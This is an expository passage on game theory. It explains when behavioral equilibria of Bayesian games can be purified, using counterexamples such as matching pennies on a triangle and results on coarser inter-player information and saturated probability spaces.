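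In equilibrium, player 1 plays $-t$ where $w_2(t)>0$ and $t$ where $w_2(t)<0$, so $e_1(t)w_2(t)=-|w_2(t)|$. Player 2 does the opposite, so $e_2(t)w_1(t)=|w_1(t)|$. The weight $\min(s,t,\tfrac12)$ doesn't change when we swap $s$ and $t$. Changing the order of integration therefore gives

$$-\int_0^1|w_2(t)|\,dt=\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1\min(s,t,\tfrac12)\,e_1(t)\,e_2(s)\,ds\,dt=\int_0^1|w_1(s)|\,ds .$$

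The left-hand side is at most zero and the right-hand side is at least zero, so both are zero. Since $w_1$ and $w_2$ are continuous, they are zero at every type. So in any equilibrium, every type is indifferent between the two signs.

For $t<1/2$, the derivative of $w_i(t)$ is $\int_t^1e_i(s)\,ds$, and this must be zero as well. Subtracting its values at two points gives

$$\int_x^y e_i(s)\,ds=0\qquad\text{whenever } 0<x<y<\tfrac12 .$$

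If player $i$'s strategy were pure, the set of types at which she plays $t$ would contain exactly half of every interval inside $[0,1/2]$. No such set exists, by the same argument as on $[0,1]$, so the game has no pure equilibrium.

The same calculation shows that in every equilibrium $e_i(t)=0$ at almost every type below 1/2, so these types must randomize evenly. The types above 1/2 need not randomize. They can, for instance, play $t$ on $[1/2,3/4)$ and $-t$ on $[3/4,1]$. No opponent distinguishes between actions that exceed 1/2 in size, so these types only need to play positive and negative actions equally often overall.

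### How far the failure reaches

When a strategy has no strong purification, a looser pure substitute might still preserve the equilibrium, as "always $t$" does in the one-player example. In the two-player game, no weaker notion of equivalence can provide such a substitute, because the game has a behavioral equilibrium but no pure one. Pure strategies can still match the expected payoffs, as the results on finite lists of payoffs guarantee. For example, if both players always play their own type, each earns 0, as in the behavioral equilibrium. But player 1 could then gain about 0.35 on average by playing $-t$ instead.

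The failure disappears when actions are discrete. Suppose the players may choose only multiples of $1/n$. Types that share the same nearest multiple form a group, in which the lower half plays that multiple and the upper half plays its negative. Actions are then symmetric around zero, so the signs don't matter to the opponent, and every type plays an action whose size is as close to its type as the grid allows. This is a pure equilibrium for every $n$. As the grid gets finer, however, the sign alternates more often across types, and the strategies don't converge to any pure strategy.

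He and colleagues observe that bids are discrete in practice, but economists treat them as continuous so that they can use calculus and avoid complicated combinatorial arguments. In this game, that simplification eliminates the pure equilibria that every finite version has, though it is probably harmless in most applications.

The same failure occurs when any uncountable compact metric space replaces the interval $[-1,1]$. Every such space has a continuous map onto $[-1,1]$, so we can use it as both players' action set and let their payoffs depend on the images of their actions under this map. A pure equilibrium of the new game would yield one of the original game, so the new game has none. Since the classical results still hold for countable action sets, the general theorem for compact action sets fails exactly when the sets are uncountable.

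A pure equilibrium can exist even when types are uniformly distributed on $[0,1]$. Suppose we replace each player's type $t$ in the payoffs by $2t$ when $t<1/2$ and by $2t-1$ when $t\ge1/2$. Each value now comes from two types, one in each half of the interval. If the lower type plays the value and the upper type plays its negative, the result is a pure equilibrium with uniformly distributed actions. In the original game, no two types have the same payoffs, so the players have no payoff-irrelevant information to use in place of randomization. Khan and Zhang (2014) proved in *On the existence of pure-strategy equilibria in games with private information* that games of this kind always have pure equilibria when the type spaces are sufficiently rich.

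The game is artificial, and many economic models with a continuum of actions, such as the all-pay auction, do have pure equilibria. It matters because it contradicts a general claim that looked like a routine extension of the finite case. In *On the diffuseness of incomplete information game*, He and Sun (2014) describe the existence of pure equilibria with general action spaces as a natural conjecture after Radner and Rosenthal's result, and trace it to Theorem 6.2 in Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole's 1991 game theory textbook. The 1999 game refutes that theorem. According to He and colleagues, Fudenberg and Tirole considered continuous payoffs, compact action sets, private values and conditionally independent types, all of which the game has. On the same page, Fudenberg and Tirole remarked that pure equilibria would need further regularity conditions in games without private values and conditional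 independence. They evidently expected correlated types and interdependent payoffs to cause the trouble, but a continuum of actions is enough to cause it.

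## Why do correlated types block purification even with two actions?

The two-player game with actions in $[-1,1]$ had independent types but no pure equilibrium, because its actions formed a continuum. Matching pennies has only two actions per player, but correlated types can eliminate its pure equilibria too. Pure equilibria survived in the penny game with the states "flat" and "rising", where types were correlated only through a common state with two values. Correlation can eliminate them when every type of one player has a different belief about the other player's type, because a pure strategy may then have to satisfy a separate requirement for each belief.

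### The density condition

Even existence theorems for randomized equilibria usually limit how strongly types may be correlated. Most do so through the density condition, which requires the common prior $\lambda$ to have a density $q$ with respect to the product $\lambda_1\otimes\dots\otimes\lambda_n$ of its marginals. Einy and Haimanko (2022), in *Pure-strategy Equilibrium in Bayesian Potential Games with Absolutely Continuous Information*, note that this condition holds when types are independent or have a joint density, and that nearly all existence results for Bayesian games assume it. It fails when two players observe the same uniformly distributed number, because their types always lie on the diagonal of the unit square, which has area zero. The condition does not restrict how the components of a single player's type depend on one another, as He and colleagues point out.

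The density lets us write player $i$'s expected payoff as an integral over independent types:

$$U_i(g)=\int_T\int_A w_i(a,t)\,g_1(t_1;da_1)\cdots g_n(t_n;da_n)\,\lambda_1(dt_1)\cdots\lambda_n(dt_n),\qquad w_i(a,t)=u_i(a,t)\,q(t).$$

The function $w_i$ is the payoff multiplied by the density. In the game with payoffs $w_i$ and independent types, every strategy profile gives the same expected payoffs as in the original game, so the two games have the same equilibria.

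For example, suppose two players draw independent uniform types $t_1$ and $t_2$ and play matching pennies, but the bet counts only if $t_1\le t_2$. They face the same choices as if nature had drawn their types uniformly from the triangle where $t_1\le t_2$ and the bet always counted, except that expected payoffs are half as large. The triangle version has correlated types and payoffs that don't depend on them, while the original has independent types but makes each player's payoff depend on both types, so private values fail. Purification with finite actions relied on both independence and private values, and reweighting the payoffs to make the types independent gives up private values.

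### Why a randomized equilibrium still exists

In *Distributional Strategies for Games with Incomplete Information*, Milgrom and Weber used the density condition to make expected payoffs continuous in the strategies. With finitely many actions, a player's expected payoff is a finite sum of integrals of the form

$$\int_T w_i(a,t)\,g_1(t_1;a_1)\cdots g_n(t_n;a_n)\,\lambda_1(dt_1)\cdots\lambda_n(dt_n).$$

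The function $w_i(a,t)$ is integrable, so finite sums of products of functions of the single types approximate it as closely as we like on average. If we replace $w_i$ with one such product, the integral becomes a product of $n$ integrals, each continuous in one player's strategy in the weak-star topology. The probabilities $g_j(t_j;a_j)$ never exceed 1, so the error in the expected payoff is small for all strategy profiles at once, and the payoff is continuous. The fixed-point argument we used for finitely many states then gives a behavioral equilibrium.

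The argument needs the density. Suppose both players observe the same uniform number and choose heads when its $r$-th binary digit is 0. Their choices always match, whatever $r$ is. As $r$ grows, each strategy converges to a fair coin toss at every type, but two players who toss independent fair coins match only half the time.

When action sets are compact and payoffs are continuous in actions, Einy and Haimanko use the topology from *Generalized Equilibrium Results for Games with Incomplete Information*. It is the coarsest topology in which the integral of $v(a_i,t_i)$ varies continuously with player $i$'s strategy for every function $v$ that is measurable in the type, continuous in the action and bounded by an integrable function of the type. Balder proved that the sets of behavioral strategies are compact in this topology and that, under the density condition, expected payoffs are continuous.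 *Existence of Bayesian Equilibria in Incomplete Information Games without Common Priors* (2025) studies whether equilibria exist when players' beliefs need not come from a common prior.

### Matching pennies on a triangle

In *Private Information and Pure-Strategy Equilibria*, Radner and Rosenthal gave the standard example of a game with two actions and no pure equilibrium. The types are uniform on the triangle $0\le t_1\le t_2\le1$, as if nature drew two independent uniform numbers and showed the smaller one to player 1 and the larger one to player 2. The payoffs are those of matching pennies and don't depend on the types.

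Player 1's type has density $2(1-t_1)$ and player 2's has density $2t_2$, so both marginals are atomless. The joint density is 2 on the triangle, which gives

$$q(t_1,t_2)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{1}{2(1-t_1)\,t_2}&\text{if } t_1\le t_2,\\[2mm]0&\text{if } t_1>t_2.\end{cases}$$

The density condition holds, so a behavioral equilibrium exists. In one such equilibrium, both players toss a fair coin at every type.

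To see that no pure equilibrium exists, let $e_1(t)$ be the probability that player 1 chooses heads at type $t$ minus the probability that she chooses tails. A pure strategy has $e_1(t)=1$ or $e_1(t)=-1$ at every type. If player 2 has type $x$, he knows that player 1's type is uniform on $[0,x]$. He therefore earns the average of $e_1$ over $[0,x]$ by choosing tails, and the negative of that average by choosing heads. If he picks the better side at every type, his expected payoff is

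$$\int_0^1 2x\,\Big|\frac1x\int_0^x e_1(t)\,dt\Big|\,dx=2\int_0^1\Big|\int_0^x e_1(t)\,dt\Big|\,dx.$$

As in the two-state penny game, both players earn 0 in every equilibrium, so player 2's best reply must earn 0 too. The inner integral is continuous in $x$, so this is possible only if

$$\int_0^x e_1(t)\,dt=0\qquad\text{for every } x\in[0,1].$$

If player 1's strategy were pure, the set of types at which she plays heads would contain exactly half of every interval $[0,x]$, and we have seen that no set does.

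The same calculation rules out other randomized equilibria. Differentiating the integral gives $e_1(t)=0$ at almost every type $t$, so player 1 must toss a fair coin at almost every type. Player 1 of type $y$ knows that player 2's type is uniform on $[y,1]$, so by the corresponding argument player 2 must do the same.

### Pure profiles with the right payoffs

Many pure profiles give the equilibrium payoff of 0. For example, both players can follow the rule that worked for independent uniform types and choose heads when their type is at most 1/2. On the triangle, both types are at most 1/2 with probability 1/4, and both exceed 1/2 with probability 1/4, so the coins match half of the time. But player 1 now plays heads with probability 3/4, so player 2 can raise their payoff from 0 to 1/2 by always choosing tails.

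A pure profile can also match the action frequencies and still fail. Let player 1 choose heads when her type is below $1-1/\sqrt2\approx0.293$, and let player 2 choose heads when his type is between about 0.372 and 0.799. Each player then chooses heads exactly half the time, and their choices match exactly half the time. This profile is payoff equivalent and distribution equivalent to the coin tosses, and it meets the support condition.

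However, player 2 can infer from a low type that player 1's type is low too, and low types of player 1 play heads. Player 1 is more likely to have chosen heads when player 2's type is below about 0.586, and tails when it is above. Player 2 can therefore earn about 0.34 on average by choosing tails below 0.586 and heads above it. The profile satisfies every part of strong purification except the clause about deviations, which is needed for the profile to be an equilibrium.

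### One requirement for every opposing type

In the model of Khan and colleagues, player 1 only had to preserve the frequency of each action in each of finitely many states for every type of player 2 to face the same odds as before. On the triangle, a player 2 of type $x$ cares about the integral of $e_1$ over $[0,x]$, so each type cares about a different integral.

Player 1 can satisfy any finite number of these requirements. If she divides $[0,1]$ into $n$ equal intervals and plays heads on the lower half of each, player 2 faces even odds when his type is $1/n,2/n,\dots,1$. At every type in between, heads is more likely than tails, so player 2 earns $\tfrac1{2n}$ on average by always choosing tails.

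We can see the difference in the densities. In the two-state penny game,

$$q(t_1,t_2)=2\cdot\frac{1}{1+2t_1}\cdot\frac{1}{1+2t_2}+2\cdot\frac{2t_1}{1+2t_1}\cdot\frac{2t_2}{1+2t_2},$$

which is a sum of two products. Player 1's strategy therefore affects player 2 only through two integrals, whatever player 2's type is. The density on the triangle is not a finite sum of products. If it were a sum of $J$ products $\alpha_j(t_1)\beta_j(t_2)$, then for each fixed $t_2$ it would be a combination of the same $J$ functions $\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_J$ of $t_1$. But any $J+1$ different values of $t_2$ give $J+1$ linearly independent functions, because each is positive on a different interval $[0,t_2]$ and zero above it.

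Finite sums of products approximate the density on the triangle, which is enough to prove that the payoffs are continuous and that a behavioral equilibrium exists. But exact purification by the Dvoretzky-Wald-Wolfowitz theorem requires a finite sum that equals the density.

### Secret events

The idea of secret, objective events helps to explain what player 1 lacks on the triangle. Forges and Ray (2024), in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*, trace it to the 1974 article by Robert Aumann that their title quotes. Aumann called an event secret for a player if she can observe it and it is independent of everything the other players know together, and objective if all players assign it the same probability, as they do under a common prior. A player who bases her choice on such events is in effect tossing a private coin. Aumann showed that if every player has an atomless supply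 of them, the equilibrium payoffs from these strategies are exactly the payoffs of the mixed equilibria of the game without types.

On the triangle, an event $t_1\in S$ is secret for player 1 only if $S$ contains the same share of $[0,x]$ for almost every $x$, and that share must then be 0 or 1. So player 1 has no private coin of any bias, even though her type is continuously distributed. In the two-state penny game, by contrast, the event that her type is in $[1/4,3/4]$ is secret because it has probability 1/2 in both states.

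*On pure-strategy equilibria in games with correlated information* (Khan and Zhang, 2018) extends Aumann's approach to Bayesian games with finitely many players and actions. Types may be correlated, but payoffs must not depend on types. It requires an "atomless independent supplement", meaning that each player's information must contain, apart from whatever is correlated with the other players' types, an atomless part that is independent of those types. On the triangle, for instance, it would be enough to give each player a second uniform number, independent of everything else, and let her choose heads when this number is below 1/2.

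Under their conditions, the mixed equilibrium payoffs of the game without types coincide with the expected payoffs of the objective pure equilibria of the Bayesian game. The restriction to objective equilibria matters because correlated types can also help players coordinate. Suppose two people want to meet at the opera or at a boxing match. They earn 2 and 1 at the opera, 1 and 2 at the match, and 0 each if they miss each other. If their types are always in the same half of $[0,1]$, and each half is equally likely, they can go to the opera when their types are low and to the match when they are high. Each then earns 3/2 on average, which no mixed equilibrium of the game without types provides, but the events they use are not secret.

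When payoffs depend on types, secrecy does not guarantee a pure equilibrium. In the version of the triangle game where the bet counts only if $t_1\le t_2$, the types are independent and every event that player 1 observes is secret. But the game has no pure equilibrium, because player 2's payoff depends directly on player 1's type.

### Coarser inter-player information

He and Sun (2019), in *Pure-strategy equilibria in Bayesian games*, address correlation and interdependent payoffs together with a condition they call "coarser inter-player information". In games with finitely many actions, atomless marginals and the density condition, it restricts how much of a player's information affects the other players' density-weighted payoffs.

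He and Sun (2018), in slides for a talk with the same title, state the condition in a simple and a general form. For the simple form, choose for player $i$ a countably generated sigma-algebra $\mathcal G_i$ contained in her own. It represents the part of her information that matters to others. Player $i$ has simple coarser inter-player information if

1. her type space has no $\mathcal G_i$-atom, so on no event of positive probability does $\mathcal G_i$ reveal everything she observes, up to null sets;
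2. for every other player $l$, every action profile and all types of the players other than $i$, the density-weighted payoff $w_l$ is $\mathcal G_i$-measurable as a function of $t_i$.

The general form also lets the rest of her information affect others, but only through finitely many factors. For some number $J$ and every player $l\ne i$,

$$w_l(a,t)=\sum_{j=1}^J w_l^j(a,t)\prod_{s=1}^n\rho_s^j(t_s),$$

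where each $w_l^j$ is integrable with respect to the product of the marginals and depends on $t_i$ only through $\mathcal G_i$. The factors $\rho_s^j$ are nonnegative and integrable, and they may depend on the whole of a player's type. The game satisfies the condition if every player does. Player $i$'s own payoff may depend on her type in any way.

If types are independent and values are private, player $i$'s type does not enter the others' weighted payoffs, so we can take $\mathcal G_i$ to contain only the empty event and the whole type space. The condition then requires only that the type be atomless. The same trivial $\mathcal G_i$ works with private values and $m$ common states. In that case, $J=m$, and $\rho_s^k$ is the density of player $s$'s type in state $k$ relative to her marginal distribution.

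### Why the condition is sufficient

Start from a behavioral equilibrium $g$ and look for a pure strategy $f_i$ to replace $g_i$. Write $f_i(t_i;a_i)$ for the function that equals 1 if $f_i$ takes action $a_i$ at type $t_i$ and 0 otherwise. Given an action profile $a$ and the other players' types, player $i$'s strategy enters the weighted payoff of player $l$ through the integrals

$$\int_{T_i} w_l^j(a,t)\,\rho_i^j(t_i)\,g_i(t_i;a_i)\,\lambda_i(dt_i),\qquad j=1,\dots,J.$$

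There is one such list for each combination of the others' types, so there may be a continuum of integrals to preserve. But $w_l^j$ depends on $t_i$ only through $\mathcal G_i$, so we can replace the rest of the integrand by its conditional expectation given $\mathcal G_i$. All of the integrals therefore stay the same if

$$E\big[\rho_i^j f_i(\cdot\,;a_i)\,\big|\,\mathcal G_i\big]=E\big[\rho_i^j g_i(\cdot\,;a_i)\,\big|\,\mathcal G_i\big]\qquad\text{for every } j \text{ and } a_i.$$

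This is a finite list of equations between conditional expectations. For player $i$'s own payoff, we add one function for each action, her expected weighted payoff from that action against $g_{-i}$, so the list remains finite.

Because the type space has no $\mathcal G_i$-atom, the conditional version of Lyapunov's theorem gives a pure strategy that satisfies all the equations. Askoura and Sbihi (2022) give a new elementary proof of this theorem in *A bang-bang principle for the conditional expectation vector measure*. They credit the version for several functions to Soler and the version for a single function to Dynkin and Evstigneev. From it they derive a conditional counterpart of the Dvoretzky-Wald-Wolfowitz theorem, in which a partition of the types can reproduce the conditional expectations of any finite list of integrable functions weighted by the action probabilities.

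Replacing $g_i$ by $f_i$ leaves the other players' payoffs unchanged whatever strategies they use, so we can replace the strategies one player at a time. After all the replacements, every strategy of player $i$ earns her what it earned against $g_{-i}$, and $f_i$ earns what $g_i$ earned. The pure profile is therefore strongly payoff equivalent to $g$ and is an equilibrium.

### Testing the condition on the triangle

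For each $t_2$, player 2's weighted payoff on the triangle is nonzero when $t_1\le t_2$ and zero when $t_1>t_2$. In the simple form of the condition, $\mathcal G_1$ must therefore contain every interval $[0,t_2]$. These intervals generate all the events player 1 can observe, so the whole type space is a $\mathcal G_1$-atom and the simple form fails. The general form also fails for every choice of $\mathcal G_i$ and factors, because it would imply the existence of a pure equilibrium, which this game does not have.

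A slightly coarser prior satisfies the condition. Let $[0,1]$ be divided into $n$ equal intervals, and let the types be uniform on all pairs in which player 1's interval is the same as player 2's or lies to its left. This turns the sloping edge of the triangle into a staircase. The density now depends on each type only through its interval, so $\mathcal G_i$ need only contain the $n$ intervals and their unions. If both players choose heads on the lower half of every interval, each faces even odds at every type, so these strategies form a pure equilibrium.

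As $n$ grows, the staircase approaches the triangle, but the pure strategies alternate faster and faster between heads and tails and do not converge to a pure equilibrium of the triangle game. He and Sun prove that their condition is also necessary and sufficient to rule out this failure. Under it, if a sequence of games converges, any sequence of their pure equilibria has a subsequence that converges to a pure equilibrium of the limit game.

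### In what sense the condition is necessary

A game can violate the condition and still have a pure equilibrium. If both players on the triangle win 1 whenever their coins match, "always heads" is an equilibrium. He and Sun's necessity theorem concerns classes of games. Each class has a fixed set of at least two players, fixed type spaces, and fixed sigma-algebras $\mathcal G_i$ on which the marginals are still atomless. It contains all the games in which player $i$'s information affects the others only as these $\mathcal G_i$ allow. Every game in the class has coarser inter-player information if pure equilibria exist either in all its games whose payoffs don't depend on types or in all its games with independent types.

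So if some player has a $\mathcal G_i$-atom, the class contains a game that has no pure equilibrium solely because types are correlated, and another that has none solely because payoffs are interdependent. The triangle game and its version with a conditional bet are such a pair.

Einy and Haimanko identify a large family of games for which the condition is unnecessary. In a Bayesian potential game, whenever one player changes her action, her payoff and a single function $p(a,t)$, common to all players, change by the same amount at every type profile. The best-known examples are congestion games, in which players choose among roads or other shared resources. Under the density condition, some behavioral profile maximizes the expected value of $p$. This expected value is linear in each player's strategy, so we can replace the strategies with pure ones, one at a time, without lowering it. No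 player can gain by deviating from the resulting pure profile, because her gain would raise the expected value of $p$ above its maximum.

The replacement need not preserve the odds that the opponents face, and it works even if types have atoms. It also works for compact action sets if $p$ is upper semicontinuous in actions, meaning that it never jumps down in the limit. Matching pennies has no potential. Starting from two heads, player 2 gains 2 by switching, then player 1 does, and after two more such moves both are back at heads. A potential would have to rise by 2 with each move, which is impossible because the four moves return to the same actions.

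### An all-pay auction with interdependent values

He and Sun use their condition to study an all-pay auction with $n$ bidders, each of whom has private information about everyone's value. Bidder $i$ observes a vector of signals $(t_i^1,\dots,t_i^n)$, in which $t_i^l$ is relevant to the value of bidder $l$. The prize is worth

$$v_i=t_i^i+\sum_{l\ne i}\kappa_{il}\,t_l^i+c_i$$

to bidder $i$, where the weights $\kappa_{il}$ are nonnegative and $c_i\ge0$ can represent her initial wealth. Each bidder's vector has a density and is independent of the other vectors. Its components are affiliated, which roughly means that high values of some make high values of the others more likely. Bidders have constant absolute risk aversion and may also stay out.

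The signal $t_i^i$ affects only bidder $i$'s own value. Let $\mathcal G_i$ contain the events that depend only on her other $n-1$ signals. The other bidders' payoffs depend on her information only through $\mathcal G_i$, and since her signals have a joint density, $t_i^i$ is still continuously distributed given her other signals. So there is no $\mathcal G_i$-atom, and she can use $t_i^i$ instead of a coin flip even though it affects her own payoff.

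The theorem requires finitely many actions, so He and Sun first restrict the bids to a grid. They verify the condition for fine enough grids and obtain a pure equilibrium. A limit argument then gives a monotone pure equilibrium of the auction with a continuum of bids. The published article also has applications to auctions with externalities and price competition between firms with private information.

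### Feasible actions that depend on types

The purification theorems of Barelli and Duggan also assume finitely many actions and allow correlated types and interdependent payoffs, whereas Khan and Zhang exclude any effect of types on payoffs. Finitely many actions don't guarantee a pure equilibrium when types are correlated, since the triangle game has none. Any theorem that allows correlated types must therefore restrict how the types interact. He and Sun list Barelli and Duggan's existence result as a special case of their own.

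Barelli and Duggan's model differs from others in letting the set of feasible actions vary with a player's type. They use this to obtain pure equilibria in undominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if another one never does worse and sometimes does better. For example, if three voters all prefer candidate A to candidate B, they can still all vote for B in equilibrium, because no single vote changes the result. But voting for B is dominated, and removing dominated actions from each type's feasible set before purifying ensures that the pure equilibrium doesn't use them. Barelli and Duggan also apply their results to global games, in which players receive noisy private signals about a common economic condition.

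## Can richer type spaces restore exact purification?

He and colleagues point out that the two-player game with actions in $[-1,1]$ satisfies He and Sun's condition of coarser inter-player information, because it has private values and independent types. The game still has no pure equilibrium. One remedy keeps the payoffs unchanged and gives each player much more information than a single number can represent.

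### What the unit interval lacks

A player who wants to play $t$ or $-t$ with equal probability needs a fair coin that is independent of $t$. If her type is the number $t$, she can observe only events about $t$. Her payoff depends on the exact value of $t$, so her type has no spare randomness to use as the coin.

A second number solves the problem in this game. Let her type be a pair $(s,z)$, uniform on the unit square, and let $s$ take the place of $t$ in her payoff. She can then play $s$ when $z<1/2$ and $-s$ otherwise. But the second number doesn't help with every payoff. Let $x$ be the number whose binary digits are the first digit of $s$, the first digit of $z$, the second digit of $s$, and so on. Then $x$ is uniform on $[0,1]$. If her payoff is $-\big||a|-x\big|$, she needs a coin independent of $x$, but $x$ determines both $s$ and $z$, so the pair doesn't contain one. Even an infinite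 sequence of numbers would not be enough, because a single number can encode all their digits. For every strategy to have an exact pure substitute, types must contain more randomness than any sequence of numbers can record.

### Loeb spaces

Loeb spaces, which Peter Loeb introduced in 1975, have this property. They come from nonstandard analysis, which adds infinitely large and infinitely small numbers to the real numbers while keeping the usual rules of arithmetic. In one such space, the types are $0,1,\dots,N-1$, all equally likely, where $N$ is an infinitely large whole number. A set of $m$ types has probability $m/N$, rounded to the nearest ordinary real number. Loeb showed that these rounded values extend to an ordinary probability measure. This measure is atomless because a single type has probability $1/N$, which rounds to 0.

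Call $k/N$, rounded in the same way, the position of type $k$. Positions are uniformly distributed on $[0,1]$, but infinitely many types share each position, and the player can tell them apart, for example by whether $k$ is even or odd. Of the types up to any given point, half are even, give or take one type, and one type has probability 0 after rounding. So the even types make up exactly half of the types with positions in $[0,x]$, for every $x$. If the type affects payoffs only through its position, a player can play her position when $k$ is even and its negative when $k$ is odd.

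Besides the position, the type contains a uniform draw independent of it. Let $N=M^2$ and write $k=qM+r$ with $q$ and $r$ between 0 and $M-1$. Rounding $q/M$ gives the position, and rounding $r/M$ gives the draw. We saw that if a player with type $t$ in the unit interval takes action 1 with probability $t$, no pure strategy matches her under all the densities $1,2t,3t^2,\dots$ at once. On the Loeb space, the pure strategy "take action 1 if $r/M$ is less than the position" matches her under all of them.

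According to He and colleagues, Khan and Sun proved in 1999 that pure equilibria exist when the type spaces are atomless Loeb spaces. Loeb and Sun then generalized the Dvoretzky-Wald-Wolfowitz theorem itself in 2006. Let $g$ be a behavioral strategy on a space $T$ with atomless Loeb measures $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_m$, and let the actions form a complete separable metric space, such as an interval or a Euclidean space. Then there is a pure strategy $g^*$ with

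$$\mu_k\{t: g^*(t)\in B\}=\int_T g(t;B)\,\mu_k(dt)$$

for every Borel set $B$ of actions and every $k$. If the action space is compact, a pure strategy can also match the integrals of countably many payoff functions at once. From this Loeb and Sun derived a strong purification for every behavioral profile in games with finitely many players, compact action sets, private values and types that are atomless and conditionally independent.

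### Saturated spaces

The theorem doesn't depend on infinitely large numbers. A probability space is saturated if, within each event of positive probability, it takes uncountably many events to generate all the others, up to null sets. The unit interval is not saturated because the countably many intervals with rational endpoints generate all its Borel sets. According to Keisler (2025), in *Probability Theory with Continuous Model Theory*, atomless Loeb spaces are saturated, and so is the space of outcomes of uncountably many independent uniform draws, but no probability measure on the Borel sets of a separable metric space is saturated.

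*Relaxed Large Economies with Infinite-Dimensional Commodity Spaces* (Khan and Sagara, 2018) traces early forms of saturation to papers by Dorothy Maharam and Shizuo Kakutani in the 1940s. The name comes from a 1984 paper by Douglas Hoover and Jerome Keisler, who used a different but equivalent definition. Suppose a player can compute $s$ from her type, and take any joint distribution of $(s,a)$ in which $s$ keeps its distribution. If her type space is saturated, she can choose $a$ as a function of her type so that $(s,a)$ has exactly this joint distribution. If $s$ is the part of her type that matters for payoffs and $a$ is her action, this is already a purification theorem.

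Keisler and Sun (2009), in *Why Saturated Probability Spaces Are Necessary*, show that one case of this property is enough to identify a saturated space. If $s$ is atomless and some joint distribution of $(s,a)$ is always attainable on an atomless space but not always on the unit interval, that atomless space is saturated. One such distribution pairs a uniform number with an independent fair coin flip. So an atomless type space is saturated exactly when, for every uniform number the player can compute from her type, her type also determines a fair coin flip independent of that number.

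Podczeck extended the Loeb-Sun theorem to all saturated spaces in 2009, using extreme-point methods in the tradition of Lindenstrauss. Loeb and Sun (2009), in *Purification and saturation*, made the same extension using a technique of Hoover and Keisler for transferring results from Loeb spaces to other saturated spaces. Both proofs assumed compact action spaces and payoffs continuous in actions. Wang and Zhang (2010), in *Purification, Saturation and the Exact Law of Large Numbers*, allowed any complete separable metric space of actions and required payoffs only to be measurable.

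In their proof, the player draws an action from $g(t)$ in advance for every possible type $t$, independently across types. The draws assign one action to each type, as a pure strategy does. A law of large numbers across types should then make the realized frequencies and payoffs equal to their expected values. This argument fails on the unit interval because independent draws are never jointly measurable in the usual sense unless almost all of them are constant. Yeneng Sun had developed a larger framework in which the draws are jointly measurable and the law holds exactly, and Wang and Zhang show that this framework is available if and only if the type space is saturated. Almost every outcome of the draws is then a valid pure substitute for $g$, so the method produces many substitutes at once.

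### The roulette-wheel proof

Greinecker and Podczeck found a much shorter proof, which uses a single uniform draw contained in the player's type instead of the law of large numbers. Let $\mu$ be the distribution of types on a saturated space $T$, and let $g$ be a behavioral strategy.

They begin by writing the random choice as a function of the type and a uniform draw. There is a measurable function $h$ such that, when $r$ is uniform on $[0,1]$, $h(t,r)$ has distribution $g(t)$ for every type $t$. A player who can draw $r$ could therefore carry out her strategy by playing $h(t,r)$. When actions are real numbers, we can take $h(t,r)$ to be the smallest action $a$ such that $g(t)$ assigns probability at least $r$ to actions no greater than $a$. For example, if $g(t)$ is uniform on $[0,t]$, then $h(t,r)=rt$.

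Next, let $\mathcal G$ be a sigma-algebra, generated by countably many events, that contains all the events needed to compute $g$ and the payoffs on a countable list. Such a $\mathcal G$ exists even if there is a continuum of actions, because any measurable function of actions and types involves only countably many events about types. For instance, knowing which of countably many events contain $t$ is enough to determine, for each action $a$ and number $c$, whether $v(a,t)\le c$.

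The third step, where the proof needs saturation, finds a randomizing device in the rest of the player's information. We saw that an atomless space contains an infinite sequence of independent fair coins. A saturated space contains an uncountable family of them, and all but countably many are jointly independent of $\mathcal G$.

To see why, let $\varepsilon_i$ equal 1 if coin $i$ shows heads and $-1$ if it shows tails. Multiply these variables together over each nonempty finite set $F$ of coins, and call the product $\varepsilon_F$. Each product has mean square 1, and any two different products are uncorrelated. Bessel's inequality then gives, for every event $D$,

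$$\sum_F\Big(\int_D\varepsilon_F\,d\mu\Big)^2\le\mu(D).$$

A sum of uncountably many positive numbers is infinite, so only countably many of these integrals are nonzero. If we discard the coins that appear in the nonzero integrals, $D$ is independent of all the remaining coins taken together. We can do this for each event in a countable collection that generates $\mathcal G$ and is closed under intersections. We discard only countably many coins, so uncountably many remain. The player can use a sequence of these as the binary digits of a number $w(t)$, which is uniform on $[0,1]$ and independent of $\mathcal G$. Robert Aumann called such a device a secret roulette wheel when it is also independent of the other players' information.

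Finally, the player reads the draw off her own type and plays

$$g^*(t)=h(t,w(t)).$$

This is a pure strategy, because $t$ determines $w(t)$. Given everything in $\mathcal G$, the number $w(t)$ is still uniform, so the action has the same conditional distribution as under $g$. For every event $D$ in $\mathcal G$ and every measurable set $B$ of actions,

$$\mu\{t\in D: g^*(t)\in B\}=\int_D g(t;B)\,\mu(dt).$$

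Taking $D=T$ shows that the overall distribution of actions is the same. Each payoff on the list also keeps its expected value, because it depends only on the action and on information in $\mathcal G$. To preserve the distribution of actions in each common state, we include in $\mathcal G$ the densities of the type distributions in the different states. The support condition holds because $h(t,r)$ lies in the support of $g(t)$ for almost every $r$.

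The extreme-point proof works only for finitely many measures or payoffs. The roulette wheel preserves the whole joint distribution of actions and relevant information, so the number of measures or payoffs no longer matters. Khan and Sagara describe the same division between finite and infinite lists for compact action sets. Atomless types are enough to match a finite list of integrals, a result they attribute to a 1972 book by Jack Warga, while the theorems for infinite lists assume saturation.

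### How the wheel solves the earlier examples

Suppose that the player's type space is saturated, and that her payoff is $-\big||a|-s(t)\big|$, where $s(t)$ is a uniform number that she computes from her type. In the strategy that randomizes evenly between $s(t)$ and $-s(t)$, we can take $h(t,r)=s(t)$ for $r<1/2$ and $h(t,r)=-s(t)$ otherwise. The pure substitute is then

$$g^*(t)=\begin{cases}s(t)&\text{if } w(t)<1/2,\\-s(t)&\text{if } w(t)\ge1/2.\end{cases}$$

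It earns 0, and its actions are uniform on $[-1,1]$. The event $S$ that $w(t)<1/2$ contains exactly half of the types with $s(t)\le x$, for every $x$. No such set exists on the unit interval, because the intervals there generate every event the player can observe. Here the sets $\{t : s(t)\le x\}$ generate only the events determined by $s(t)$, and $S$ is not one of them.

The two-player game gains a pure equilibrium in the same way. If each player uses their own wheel to choose a sign, each faces the same distribution of actions as in the randomized equilibrium, so no type can gain by deviating.

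### When payoffs depend on other players' information

Greinecker and Podczeck also use the wheel to purify strategies in games where neither private values nor conditional independence holds. They divide each player's information into two parts. The first part is saturated and independent of all the other players' first parts taken together. The second is countably generated and otherwise unrestricted, so it can include an infinite sequence of numerical signals about another player's first part.

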